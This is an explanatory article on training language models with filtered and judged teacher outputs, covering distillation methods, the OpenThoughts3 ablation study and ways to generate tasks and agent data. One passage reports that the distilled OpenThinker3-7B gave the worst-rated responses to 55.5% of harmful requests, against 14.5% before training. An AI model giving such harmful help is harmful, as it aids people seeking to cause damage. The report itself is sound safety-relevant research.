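# Training a language model on a teacher model's filtered and judged outputs

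## How a teacher model's outputs become training data

Companies train a language model in two phases. Pretraining teaches the model to predict text from a very large collection of documents. Post-training then teaches it to answer questions, write code and decline some requests. People once wrote most of the examples for post-training, but other language models now write a large share of them.

Usually, a teacher model produces outputs and a student model trains on the ones that pass a filter. To filter them, developers have a program check the teacher's answers or another language model grade them. The teacher need not be larger or stronger than the student. For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose training answers often came from older saved versions of itself, while others came from a model whose parameters anyone can download.

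### The basic terms

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer, which is tiny for anything longer than a sentence. Practitioners therefore add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. A token with probability 0.5 has a log-probability of about −0.69, and one with probability 0.01 has about −4.6.

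Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and may continue a question with more questions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on prompts with finished answers, raising the log-probability of each token in those answers. Preference training uses two answers to the same prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected, and makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the common method today, trains the model directly on these pairs. Older methods first use the pairs to train a reward model, which gives any answer a single numerical score. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score can come from a reward model or from a verifier, a program that checks an answer mechanically.

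KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a teacher's distribution $q$ and a student's distribution $p$ over the same options $z$,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_z q(z)\log\frac{q(z)}{p(z)}.$$

The divergence is zero when the teacher and student assign the same probabilities. Otherwise, its value can depend on the direction of measurement. If the teacher assigns two options probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the student assigns each 0.5, the divergence is about 0.37 from teacher to student and about 0.51 from student to teacher.

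### Two meanings of distillation

Distillation is the general word for passing ability from one model to another, and people use it for two rather different procedures.

The technical meaning of distillation comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They trained a small network to reproduce all the probabilities that a large one assigns, including those of the wrong answers. In their example, a classifier given a photograph of a BMW assigns a tiny probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot". The difference carries information about which things resemble each other. An ordinary label omits this information because it marks BMW as right and everything else as equally wrong.

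Probabilities so close to zero barely affect training, so Hinton and colleagues flattened the distribution with a temperature $T$. The network computes a raw score $z_i$, called a logit, for each class $i$, and the scores become probabilities by

$$q_i=\frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}.$$

At $T=1$ this is the network's normal output, and a higher $T$ moves probability toward the unlikely classes. On a standard test of handwritten digits, a small network made 146 errors after ordinary training and 74 when it was also trained to match the softened outputs of a large network, which made 67. In another experiment, the researchers removed every 3 from the student's training data. After they corrected one bias term, the student still recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test, because the teacher's probabilities on other digits carried information about what a 3 looks like.

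Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, brought the idea to machine translation, and their work links the two meanings. Their word-level version applies the 2015 method at every position of a sentence:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{j}\sum_{k} q(y_j=k\mid x,\,y_{<j})\,\log p(y_j=k\mid x,\,y_{<j}).$$

Here $x$ is the source sentence (or the prompt), $y_{<j}$ is the text before position $j$, and $k$ runs over the vocabulary. Minimizing this loss also minimizes the KL divergence from teacher to student at each position, because the two differ only by a term that depends on the teacher alone.

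Matching the teacher over whole sentences would require a sum over every possible sentence, which is infeasible. Kim and Rush instead trained a teacher, had it write one high-probability translation of each source sentence, and trained the student on those translations as if a person had written them. They acknowledged that this looks like a poor approximation, and in the English-German experiments a single output held on average about 1.3% of the teacher's probability. Even so, their best student ran ten times faster than its teacher with little loss in quality.

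In everyday use, distillation means training one model on text that another model wrote. *Pedagogically-Inspired Data Synthesis for Language Model Knowledge Distillation* (2026) gives two reasons for using text instead of matching the teacher's token probabilities. Different models split text into different tokens, so their probabilities do not line up, and companies do not release the parameters of their proprietary models. Training on text avoids both problems. According to *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026), most recent distillation of large language models works this way. Current reviews such as *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) call matching probabilities token-level distillation and training on the teacher's text sequence-level distillation.

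### One prompt through four stages

A pipeline of the second kind has four stages: obtain a task, obtain answers, filter or grade them, and train. An invented arithmetic problem can illustrate the record each stage produces.

The first stage yields a prompt. A person may have written it, or the teacher may have generated it from a handful of samples. Here the developers also know the result and store it alongside:

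```
{"prompt": "Pens cost 2 euros for a pack of 3. What do 12 pens cost?",
 "reference": "8 euros"}
```

In the second stage the teacher answers the prompt several times. Because it picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, the answers differ, and the record is now the prompt with a list of candidates. The third stage adds verdicts. A verifier compares each result with the reference, and a judge, which is a language model with grading instructions, scores the survivors out of ten:

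| Candidate answer | Verifier | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| 12 pens make 4 packs, and 4 × 2 = 8 euros. | pass | 9 |
| 8 euros. | pass | 5 |
| A pen costs about 0.70, so 12 cost about 8 euros. | pass | 4 |
| 12 × 2 = 24 euros. | fail | – |

Drawing several answers and keeping those that pass a check or score best is rejection sampling. From this table the developers can write an SFT row, a preference row, or both:

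```
{"prompt": "Pens cost 2 euros for a pack of 3. What do 12 pens cost?",
 "completion": "12 pens make 4 packs, and 4 × 2 = 8 euros."}

{"prompt": "Pens cost 2 euros for a pack of 3. What do 12 pens cost?",
 "chosen": "12 pens make 4 packs, and 4 × 2 = 8 euros.",
 "rejected": "12 × 2 = 24 euros."}
```

The field names follow *Dataset formats and types*, Hugging Face's documentation for a widely used open-source training library. The library's SFT program takes rows of the first type, and its DPO program takes rows of the second. If the teacher is a reasoning model, the completion usually also includes its reasoning trace, the step-by-step working it writes before the final answer.

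The fourth stage is training, which produces the student. Neither row records which model wrote the text, what score the judge gave it, or how many candidates failed. The student is trained on any bad outputs the filter missed, along with the rest.

Pipelines differ mainly in how much of the teacher's output they keep. To train a model specialized in industrial purchasing, *IndustryLLM* (2026) drew four answers per prompt from a large Qwen model, scored them for correctness, quality of explanation and density of reasoning, and kept only the best one. *Benchmarking and Adapting LLMs for English-Swedish Medical Question Answering* (2026) kept most of its answers. Two teachers produced five answers to each of 141,735 English exam questions, 708,675 in all. The researchers dropped answers that did not match the official result, had an empty explanation or ran unusually long, and trained on the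 remaining 578,151, about 82%.

Some developers skip the filter. In *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) trained on every answer from their teacher model because no filter they tried worked better than keeping them all.

### Why the method spread

Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration in *Alpaca*. They started with 175 instructions and answers written by people, and prompted OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to produce more in the same style. They ended with 52,000 instructions and answers, for under 500 dollars. Fine-tuning Meta's small LLaMA 7B model on them cost under 100 dollars more. In a blind comparison of the two models, the student won 90 times and the teacher 89.

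The five student authors did the judging themselves, on single-turn requests, and warned that the evaluation was limited. They also found that Alpaca often made up facts, even compared with its teacher. So the result shows that a small model can pick up a teacher's manner of answering very cheaply, but it is much weaker evidence that the model gains the teacher's knowledge. Alpaca also raised a legal question that still applies to the method, because OpenAI's terms prohibited using its models' outputs to develop competing models. This was one reason the group restricted Alpaca to academic research.

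The most obvious reason for what followed is price. In *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, a chapter of an online textbook on post-training, Lambert estimates that as of 2026 one human preference label costs at least 1 dollar, and sometimes more than 10, while a label from a model such as GPT-4o costs less than one cent. At those rates, 100,000 comparisons cost between 100,000 and a million dollars from people, and under 1,000 dollars from a model. A model judge that writes long reasoning before each verdict would cost more, but it could cost a good deal more and still be cheaper than people.

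According to Lambert, language models became reliable enough to write training data or supervise its production with GPT-4's class, while Llama 2 and GPT-3.5-Turbo were too unreliable for either. Within a year or two of those models, he says, language models wrote better answers than most people could at scale. But models have replaced human work unevenly. Leading labs still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and people still supply the benchmarks and reference answers used to measure everything else. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while a model's labels are consistent but all share the same bias.

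The datasets grew quickly once models could write them. Lambert, in *Lecture 7*, gives approximate sizes for three well-known ones, from which the last column follows by division:

| Dataset | Examples | Tokens | Tokens per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (2023) | 52,000 | 10 million | 190 |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | 1 million | 500 million | 500 |
| OpenThoughts3 (2025) | 1.2 million | 10 billion | 8,300 |

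Between Alpaca and OpenThoughts3, the number of examples rose about 23-fold and the number of tokens about a thousandfold. Most of the growth in tokens therefore comes from longer examples, which include reasoning traces. The number of different tasks grew far less than the example counts in the table, because Guha and colleagues, who built OpenThoughts3, sampled sixteen answers to each question. Its 1.2 million examples correspond to roughly 75,000 questions.

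### From InstructGPT to the recipes of 2026

*Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) begins its history with InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained in 2022 using SFT on human demonstrations, then RL against a reward model trained on human comparisons. By 2024, Meta was training Llama 3 in six rounds. In each round, a reward model selected among several sampled answers, and Meta ran SFT on the selected answers, followed by DPO. The best models from one round generated the answers for the next. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from the same year, used SFT, then DPO, then RL with verifiers.

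RL was the main source of new ability in DeepSeek's R1 (January 2025), but its training also included SFT, with one round on filtered answers from an RL-trained version of the model. DeepSeek also trained smaller Qwen and Llama models on R1's reasoning traces using only SFT. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) treats those smaller models as a standard case of distillation through text.

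The recipes of 2026 respond to a difficulty with RL at scale. When one model trains on mathematics, then code, then the use of software tools, skills from one stage tend to decay in the next. Many labs now train a separate specialist for each domain and merge the specialists afterwards. They merge them in two main ways. One is SFT on text that the specialists wrote, which is the pipeline described above. The other is on-policy distillation, in which the student writes and the teachers' probabilities score each token. Lambert and Timbers, Hugging Face and the technical reports *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *Motif 3* (2026) give this picture:

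| Model | How the final model learns from teachers |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) | SFT on text from six specialists, then one mixed RL run |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | SFT on reasoning traces from three specialists, then RL |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | SFT, then on-policy distillation from about six specialists |
| DeepSeek-V4 | On-policy distillation from more than ten specialists, in place of the mixed RL run |
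| Nemotron 3 Ultra | SFT, then two rounds of on-policy distillation from more than ten teachers |
| Motif 3 | SFT, then on-policy distillation from seven specialists |
| GLM-5 | SFT and three RL stages, with distillation from an earlier checkpoint to recover lost skills |
| Composer 2.5 | Self-distillation: the same model with a hint in its context acts as teacher |

Kimi K2.5, by contrast, went from SFT to RL, and Lambert and Timbers found no mention of multi-teacher distillation in its report.

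Most labs that add on-policy distillation say they do so because RL returns only one number for a whole attempt, while a teacher that scores every token gives far more feedback. In an example from Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a student that answers "21" to an arithmetic problem learns from RL that 21 is wrong, but not which step went wrong.

The newer method has not displaced SFT. MiMo-V2-Flash, Nemotron 3 Ultra and Motif 3 all start from an SFT model, and each of DeepSeek-V4's specialists was fine-tuned before RL. Training on a fixed set of teacher-written data is still the norm outside the largest labs, and *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* calls it the dominant paradigm. To score a student's tokens, a teacher usually has to share the student's tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens. Lambert sees this as part of the reason the newer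 method does well within a single lab's family of models. A developer who wants to learn from another company's model generally has only the text it produces.

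## One open pipeline measured step by step

Developers usually publish a finished recipe, and readers cannot tell from it which stages mattered. In a study published in June 2025, Guha and colleagues varied one stage at a time across more than 1,000 experiments, then built the OpenThoughts3 dataset using the choices that performed best.

### The design

In each experiment, the researchers produced 31,600 examples, trained a student on them with SFT, and tested it. The student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The researchers chose 31,600 because it is halfway between 10,000 and 100,000 on a logarithmic scale, and because they could afford the roughly 300 dollars that DeepSeek charged for one dataset's answers. DeepSeek-R1 was the teacher in every stage except the last.

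The score was an average over eight benchmarks: three in math (AIME 2024, AMC 2023 and MATH500), three in programming (CodeElo, CodeForces and LiveCodeBench) and two in science (GPQA Diamond and JEEBench). Before any training, the student averaged about 31. The researchers removed training examples that closely resembled benchmark questions. They also held back four tests until the recipe was final: AIME 2025, the HMMT math competition, the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, and a later set of LiveCodeBench problems.

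The researchers developed the math, code and science data separately. At each stage, they kept the option with the highest average score across eight benchmarks and started the next stage from it. A code dataset could therefore be chosen because it raised math scores.

Small differences in these results mean little. The published standard errors, mostly 0.3 to 0.6 points, come from testing the same trained model repeatedly, so they leave out the variation between training runs, which seems to be larger. By the researchers' description, three runs used the same recipe of random questions from one math source, each with one R1 answer. The resulting models scored 38.1 in the comparison of sources, 37.6 in the comparison of mixtures and 35.2 as the baseline for question filters.

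### Choosing the questions

Guha and colleagues compared 27 sources of code questions, 21 of math and 14 of science. People wrote some of the questions, for example on the Stack Exchange forums, and models wrote others. Neither kind was consistently better. OpenMath-2-Math, the best math source, consists of model-written questions and scored 38.1, while NuminaMath, a collection of competition problems written by people, scored 37.4.

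The student's score depended heavily on where the questions came from. Training on the best code source, a forum for "code golf" (puzzles that ask for the shortest possible program), gave a score of 38.8. The worst, a set of questions about database queries, gave 21.6, almost ten points below the untrained student. R1 wrote the answers in both cases, so the difference came from the questions. Only three of the fourteen science sources raised the student's average, mainly because training on science alone made it worse at programming.

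The researchers then mixed the best sources in equal parts, keeping the total at 31,600:

| Top sources mixed | Code data | Math data | Science data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.9 | 37.6 | 33.6 |
| 2 | 41.3 | 34.3 | 33.7 |
| 4 | 38.6 | 34.7 | 32.2 |
| 8 | 37.0 | 35.8 | 31.1 |
| 16 | 36.4 | 33.8 | 30.8 |

They kept two sources for code, two for science and one for math.

These sources still held millions of questions, too many to answer. For code, the best filter used GPT-4o-mini to rate each question's difficulty from 1 to 10, and the researchers kept the hardest. For math and science, they had GPT-4.1-mini answer each question and kept those with the longest answers. Compared with random selection, the average score rose from 39.7 to 43.0 for code, from 35.2 to 41.9 for math and from 33.8 to 35.9 for science. Older filters, which compare a question's wording with good and bad examples, generally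 did worse.

The math filter raised scores on the math tests from 56.6 to 66.0. The code filter didn't raise scores on the programming tests, where students scored 28.6 with random questions and 27.7 with the hardest ones, so the whole gain came from the math and science tests.

Guha and colleagues tested whether such side gains remain after science data is added. Two code datasets had produced students that scored 47.3 and 36.7 on GPQA Diamond. When the researchers mixed each dataset with the same science data, both resulting students scored 52.7. The code filter may therefore add little to a dataset that already covers math and science.

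### Sampling and filtering the answers

A developer can collect a fixed number of answers by asking the teacher many questions once or fewer questions several times. The total here stayed at 31,600 answers, so collecting sixteen per question left fewer than 2,000 questions. The results below use math and science data with exact duplicate questions removed, and code data with duplicates left in.

| Answers per question | Code data | Math data | Science data |
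|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.8 | 41.7 | 35.0 |
| 4 | 41.2 | 39.2 | 35.8 |
| 16 | 41.3 | 40.1 | 36.2 |

In their main text, the researchers call four answers per question the best choice for math, but one answer ranks first in their full results. None of these differences is much larger than the variation between runs. Cutting the number of questions sixteenfold reduced performance very little, which is the more useful finding. The researchers chose sixteen answers per question for every domain because that let them build a far larger dataset from the same pool of questions.

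The test of answer filters needed more careful controls because a filter changes both which answers remain and how many, and either change can affect the student. Guha and colleagues started each comparison with 63,200 answers, applied a filter, and drew 31,600 from what remained. They compared each result with two baselines. The first was a random half of the answers, which is the same size as the filtered sets and so shows whether the filter picks better answers than chance. The second was all 63,200 answers, which shows whether a developer who already has them gains by discarding any, though its student has the advantage of training on twice as much data.

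| Answers used | Code data | Math data | Science data |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 63,200 | 42.2 | 41.9 | 38.3 |
| Random half | 39.8 | 41.6 | 36.5 |
| Closest in wording to a strong model's answers | 42.3 | 40.7 | 36.8 |
| Shortest half for each question | 42.0 | 41.1 | 36.2 |
| Longest half for each question | 41.0 | 40.5 | 37.5 |
| Those that agree with the majority | 41.3 | 41.0 | 35.7 |
| Those that GPT-4o-mini calls correct | 40.7 | 40.0 | 35.6 |
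| Those in one language only | 40.6 | 41.1 | 37.4 |
| Those without very long paragraphs | 30.3 | 38.0 | 35.9 |

For code, most filters beat a random half of the answers, so they did pick somewhat better ones, but no filter beat the random half for math. No filter clearly beat training on all the answers in any domain, and the researchers dropped the filtering stage.

Some ways of trimming the data lowered the student's scores. In a separate test on 12,000 examples, a student trained on the full reasoning traces averaged 51.4 on four benchmarks. When the researchers dropped every example with a trace longer than 8,192 tokens, the average fell to 42.3. Part of that drop may come from training on fewer examples.

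### Changing the teacher

In the last stage, the researchers replaced R1 with two smaller reasoning models, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus. QwQ was the best teacher in every domain. Its students averaged 44.2 on code data, 44.2 on math data and 39.1 on science data, against 42.3, 41.6 and 35.9 for R1's. The R1 figures for code and math are the best equal-size results from the filter test. The study's appendix gives lower ones, 38.0 and 40.6, so QwQ leads with either set of figures, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

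Phi did badly because it often leaves out the marker that labels a block of code, and the testing software then counts the answer as wrong. The student trained on Phi's code answers scored 0.5 on the programming tests, and had presumably learned to leave out the marker too.

### The finished dataset

Guha and colleagues began with about four million questions for the final dataset. The question filters reduced these to 300,000, and removing duplicates and sampling at random reduced them to about 75,000. QwQ answered each question sixteen times, which produced 850,000 examples in math, 250,000 in code and 100,000 in science. Writing the answers took 22,000 GPU hours, and training the student took another 25,000.

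The student, OpenThinker3-7B, scored 53% on AIME 2025, one of the held-back tests. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model of the same size that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers, scored 38%. On the later LiveCodeBench problems, the scores were 52% and 34%. The researchers also report scores of 54% and 33% on GPQA Diamond, but that margin is doubtful because elsewhere in the study they give DeepSeek's model an average of 49% over 43 runs of the same test. On Humanity's Last Exam, OpenThinker3-7B scored 10%, slightly below the student's score before this training.

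Training also weakened the student's refusals. On 400 requests for harmful help, a GPT-4o judge gave the worst possible rating to 14.5% of the original Qwen model's responses and 55.5% of OpenThinker3-7B's. The training data contained no harmful requests for the student to refuse. Guha and colleagues found that the rate of worst ratings rose with each generation of their models, as reasoning scores improved.

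OpenThinker3-7B led the small models with public training data in mid-2025, but larger commercial models were already well ahead. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 76% on AIME 2025 in the researchers' tests. Later open projects used the dataset and went beyond its method. The Olmo 3 team built the SFT data for Olmo 3 Think, a fully open reasoning model, partly on OpenThoughts3 and then added RL. They write in Interconnects' *Olmo 3* that neither is enough alone at these model sizes. The Open Thoughts team now works on training data for agents, with student models of up to 32 billion parameters.

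### Limits of the study

The researchers made every choice in the pipeline using one student and one dataset size. They later trained a second student, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 100,000 of the finished examples, and its AIME 2025 score rose from almost zero to 30%. This shows that the data works for another model, but not that the same sources, filters and teacher would have performed best with it.

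They also chose greedily, fixing the top-scoring option at each stage before testing the next. They changed the teacher last, so they picked the questions and rejected the answer filters using R1's answers, while the final dataset contains QwQ's. Another combination might have done better. Picking the highest of many noisy scores also favors options that did well by chance on those eight benchmarks, so the results on the held-back tests are stronger evidence.

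Almost all of the work concerns math, code and science, where most questions have a definite answer. The one exception was a legal task, classifying Supreme Court opinions as liberal, conservative or neither. R1 was right 74% of the time. A small Qwen student reached 82% after training on only the R1 answers that agreed with the majority of five attempts. The researchers did not train a student on the unfiltered answers, so we can't tell whether the filter helped.

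### Three puzzles

**Weaker teachers that teach better.** Guha and colleagues call QwQ the weaker model because R1 averages higher across all twelve benchmarks, 65.3 against 64.2. The comparison is less simple when their results are averaged by subject. Each student score below comes from training only on data in that subject, and the R1 scores for code and math are taken from the main comparison.

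| Subject | R1's own score | QwQ's own score | R1's student | QwQ's student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 88.1 | 89.2 | 64.8 | 71.6 |
| Code | 58.8 | 59.9 | 27.2 | 29.5 |
| Science | 83.0 | 67.5 | 49.0 | 48.0 |

QwQ is weaker only in science, where its student did no better than R1's. The two columns of teacher scores track the students' scores only loosely, which needs explaining. Two teachers with nearly equal math scores produced students seven points apart, while a teacher's fifteen-point lead in science gave its student a lead of only one point.

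Filtering answers for correctness gave no improvement over using every answer. One possible reason is that the checker, GPT-4o-mini, was much weaker than the model whose answers it judged. The student's size may also matter. The team trained students on verified and unverified versions of an earlier dataset of 114,000 examples. A student with 7 billion parameters did better with the unverified data (45.0 against 41.9), but one with 32 billion did better with the verified data (64.5 against 62.1).

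Mixing sixteen code sources gave a lower score than mixing two, but the additional sources were also worse individually. The sixteen averaged 35.3 when used one at a time and scored 36.4 when mixed, so the poorer questions could explain the whole decline in code. Comparing sources of similar quality is a cleaner test of variety, and those results conflict. The two best code sources scored 38.8 and 38.4 separately and 41.3 together, while the two best math sources scored 38.1 and 37.4 separately and 34.3 together.

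## Generating the tasks

In the OpenThoughts experiments, the choice of code questions alone changed the student's average score by 17 points. Those questions came from existing collections. Developers who need tasks in a new domain, or more tasks than the collections hold, usually have a model write them. A model given the same request repeatedly tends to return variations on a few tasks, so most methods vary the model's input.

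### Growing a seed list

In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) began with 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written. At each step they showed GPT-3 eight instructions, usually six written by people and two it had generated earlier, and had it write new ones. GPT-3 then wrote an input and an answer for each instruction. For classification tasks, they had it write the answer first and then a matching input. When it wrote the inputs first, most of them fell into one class. For example, it usually wrote correct sentences for a task about spotting grammar errors.

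A new instruction joined the list only if its ROUGE-L similarity to every earlier one was below 0.7. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that series has $L$ words and the texts have $m$ and $n$ words, the score is $2L/(m+n)$. "Translate this sentence into French" and "Translate this sentence into German" score 0.8, so the filter rejects the second. The filter misses repeated tasks when their wording differs enough. For example, "How do I fall asleep faster?" and "Give me tips against insomnia" score 0, so it keeps both.

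The procedure produced 52,445 instructions. One of the researchers checked 200 of them and found that 92% described a valid task, but only 54% had a valid instruction, input and answer. Training GPT-3 on this data still raised its score on a benchmark of unfamiliar language tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, close to the 40.8 of an early InstructGPT model. Before training, GPT-3 mostly answered instructions with irrelevant, repetitive text, so it could learn a lot even from faulty examples. A student that already follows instructions has less to learn from them.

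Taori and colleagues reused the same 175 seeds for Alpaca, with a stronger teacher and a simpler procedure. *SeRL* (2025) still uses the 0.7 limit, and *SeDi-Instruct* (2025) replaces some of the seeds during training, choosing new ones from the training logs. Ge, Chan and colleagues point out in *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas* (2024) that the variety of such data comes mainly from the seeds, and that it is hard to generate tasks that differ much from them.

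### Rewriting prompts to be harder

Evol-Instruct, the method behind *WizardLM* (2023), starts from Alpaca's 52,000 instructions and rewrites each one over four rounds, producing 250,000 instructions. In each round, a program picks one of six rewriting prompts at random. Five are for making the instruction harder, for instance by adding a constraint or requiring more reasoning steps, and one is for creating a new, rarer task in the same domain. The harder version may add only 10 to 20 words, because the developers expected a dataset full of extremely complex instructions to harm the student.

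Some rewrites fail, so the developers dropped any that ChatGPT judged to add nothing or that copied phrases such as "given prompt" from the rewriting instructions. They also dropped a rewrite if the answer to it was short and contained the word "sorry", which they took as a sign that the teacher was struggling.

The developers trained LLaMA 7B on 70,000 of the instructions and compared it with Vicuna, a model trained on 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. Human raters preferred the new model by 12.4 percentage points on the developers' own test set and by 3.8 on Vicuna's. The smaller margin is more reliable because the developers had built their own test set to suit their emphasis on difficulty.

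The rewriting rules don't carry over well between domains. For example, asking for a more efficient program makes sense for code but not for chat. *Automatic Instruction Evolving for Large Language Models* (2024) therefore has a model list ways to make a given instruction harder, plan a rewrite, carry it out and correct the result.

### Prompts without a seed list

A chat model receives a conversation as one long text, with markers at the start and end of each turn. In *Magpie*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 3 only the marker that opens the user's turn. The model continues whatever text it gets, and a user's question usually follows that marker, so it wrote one. The researchers then sent the question back in the normal way and recorded the answer. On a server with four GPUs, the smaller Llama model took about an hour and a half to write three million questions and 50 hours to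 answer them.

An 8-billion-parameter base Llama model fine-tuned on Magpie data beat Meta's own chat version on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, although Meta had used over 10 million examples. More than half of the larger model's questions were requests for information. Developers have little control over the topics, though a system prompt can steer the model toward, say, mathematics or Chinese. To use the method, developers must also control the exact text that reaches the model, which they can do with downloadable models but often not with commercial ones.

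Ge and colleagues get variety from personas, short descriptions of people. They showed a model web pages and asked who would likely read or write each one, then who might be close to that person. The model gets a pediatric nurse from a page of clinical guidelines, and a chronically ill child from the nurse. After removing near-copies, they had just over a billion personas. A task prompt then includes one persona, as in "Create a challenging math problem with the following persona: a chemical kinetics researcher". Personas change the setting of a problem, but it is less clear how much they change the mathematics.

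Tasks can also come from documents. *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (2023) trained a model to predict an instruction from its answer, then ran it on passages from the web. Each passage, usually written by a person, became the answer to the model's invented instruction. *FineInstructions* (2026) instead takes about 18 million templates from real questions and fills them in from documents. One large run used 4.3 million templates to make about 1.08 billion instructions, and no template accounted for more than 0.09% of them. The number of templates used grew roughly as the number of documents to the power 0.24, so ten times as many documents used only about 1.7 times as many templates.

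### What current pipelines use

Recent pipelines combine these methods and rely on the teacher to follow much longer instructions. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) includes a typical prompt, which asks the model to plan how a batch of examples will differ in topic, length, tone and structure before writing them. The prompt forbids paraphrases and asks for messages that people would really send to an assistant. The model can compare examples within a batch, but not with those in other batches.

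The Olmo 3 team drew tasks from several sources for midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training. They generated 100 new problems from each of the 7,500 training problems in the MATH benchmark. GPT-4o-mini turned Reddit discussions into multiple-choice questions, and a Qwen model wrote reading-comprehension questions about Wikipedia passages. For a set of reasoning tasks, a program generated the problems, so another program could check the answers.

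The team tested a dataset by training briefly on it, usually mixed equally with web text. Compared with web text alone, the Reddit questions raised scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 55.6 to 58.8, but lowered them on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, from 22.4 to 21.2.

### Building tasks for agents

An agent acts in an environment, such as a website or a code repository. To create a task for an agent, the developer needs a working copy of the environment, a goal that the agent can reach there, and a test of whether the agent reached it. Lù and Reddy (2026) built all three for the A3-Synth dataset in *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*.

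The environments come from WebArena, a benchmark with its own copies of six web applications: a forum, a GitLab code host, a shop, the shop's administration panel, Wikipedia and OpenStreetMap. A model wrote 250 personas. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then explored each site as each persona for up to 20 steps and wrote two tasks per visit, for a total of 3,000 tasks. Exploring first lets the model write tasks that refer to products and pages that exist.

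Each task came with a hint describing success. For example, one task asked for a new public repository with a README file and an issue with a given title and label, and its hint listed what had to be visible at the end. Gemini 3 Pro attempted each task on a freshly reset site without seeing the hint or the persona. Gemini 3 Pro then judged the attempt using the hint and a record of the attempt, and had to look for loops and side effects before ruling on success. It passed 2,322 attempts, which Lù and Reddy split into 16,353 single steps for supervised fine-tuning.

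The student was Qwen3.5-9B. On 381 WebArena tasks that people had written, its score rose from 31.0% to 41.5%, against 51.2% for the teacher. Lù and Reddy also varied the data:

| Training data | Attempts | WebArena score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 31.0 |
| Part of the data | 285 | 32.0 |
| Part of the data | 715 | 37.0 |
| Part of the data | 1,430 | 40.2 |
| Full data | 2,322 | 41.5 |
| Failed attempts left in | 2,999 | 37.0 |
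| Reasoning removed | 2,322 | 33.6 |
| Reasoning cut to 500 characters per block | 2,322 | 31.0 |
| Reasoning cut to 250 characters per block | 2,322 | 26.8 |
| Sample judged with hints | 600 | 37.8 |
| Sample judged without hints | 600 | 35.4 |

With 381 tasks, each score has a standard error of about 2.5 points. The benefit of keeping the reasoning is therefore fairly certain, but the benefit of hints is only nine tasks and could be chance. Gains shrank quickly as data grew, and the last 892 attempts added 1.3 points. Lù and Reddy expect little benefit from adding more tasks on the same six sites unless they find a new way to write them. They did not test the pipeline without personas, so its results don't show whether personas help.

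The student also improved from 33.3% to 51.5% on WorkArena L1, a set of business software tasks absent from the training data, so it had learned more than the layout of six sites. The gain was uneven. Its score rose from 57.8% to 96.7% on ordering items but stayed at 1.7% on filtering lists.

Lù and Reddy compared three Gemini models as teachers by having each attempt the same 3,000 tasks with a reduced thinking budget, then training an older Qwen student on each model's successful attempts. The solve rates below are averages over the six sites.

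| Teacher | Tasks solved (%) | Training steps | Student's WebArena score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4 | 16,353 | 36.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.9 | 14,859 | 27.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.0 | 10,943 | 24.9 |

The newer Gemini 3.1 Pro was a worse teacher than Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro had written the tasks and judged the attempts, which may have inflated its solve rate, but its student also scored higher on WebArena, which uses programs to score the students. The amount of data explains little of the gap, since cutting the main student's data to 9,999 steps lowered its score by only 1.3 points.

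A teacher's solve rate alone does not predict its student's score. Gemini 3 Pro solved 72% of the tasks at its default thinking budget. Lù and Reddy trained Qwen3.5-9B on attempts Gemini made with a high budget, and the student scored 24.4%, lower than the untrained model. They suspect that more of Gemini's reasoning was hidden, so the student saw only a summary of it.

### How generated tasks go wrong

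**Near-duplicates.** Besides ROUGE-L, developers compare tasks with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Xu and colleagues used each prompt's distance to its nearest neighbor to remove repeats. Ge and colleagues dropped any persona whose similarity to another exceeded 0.9, and suggest a limit of 0.5 for a smaller, more varied set.

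*Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) measures variety while the model is still writing. In each round the model proposes several requests, and the procedure favors the candidate $c$ that adds most to the diversity $\tilde D$ of the existing set $E$:

$$D(c;E)=\tilde D(E\cup\{c\})-\tilde D(E).$$

The procedure can calculate $\tilde D$ from the number of distinct word sequences or from the Vendi score, which estimates how many different items a set effectively contains. The Vendi score for ten requests ranges from 1 if they are identical to 10 if they have nothing in common.

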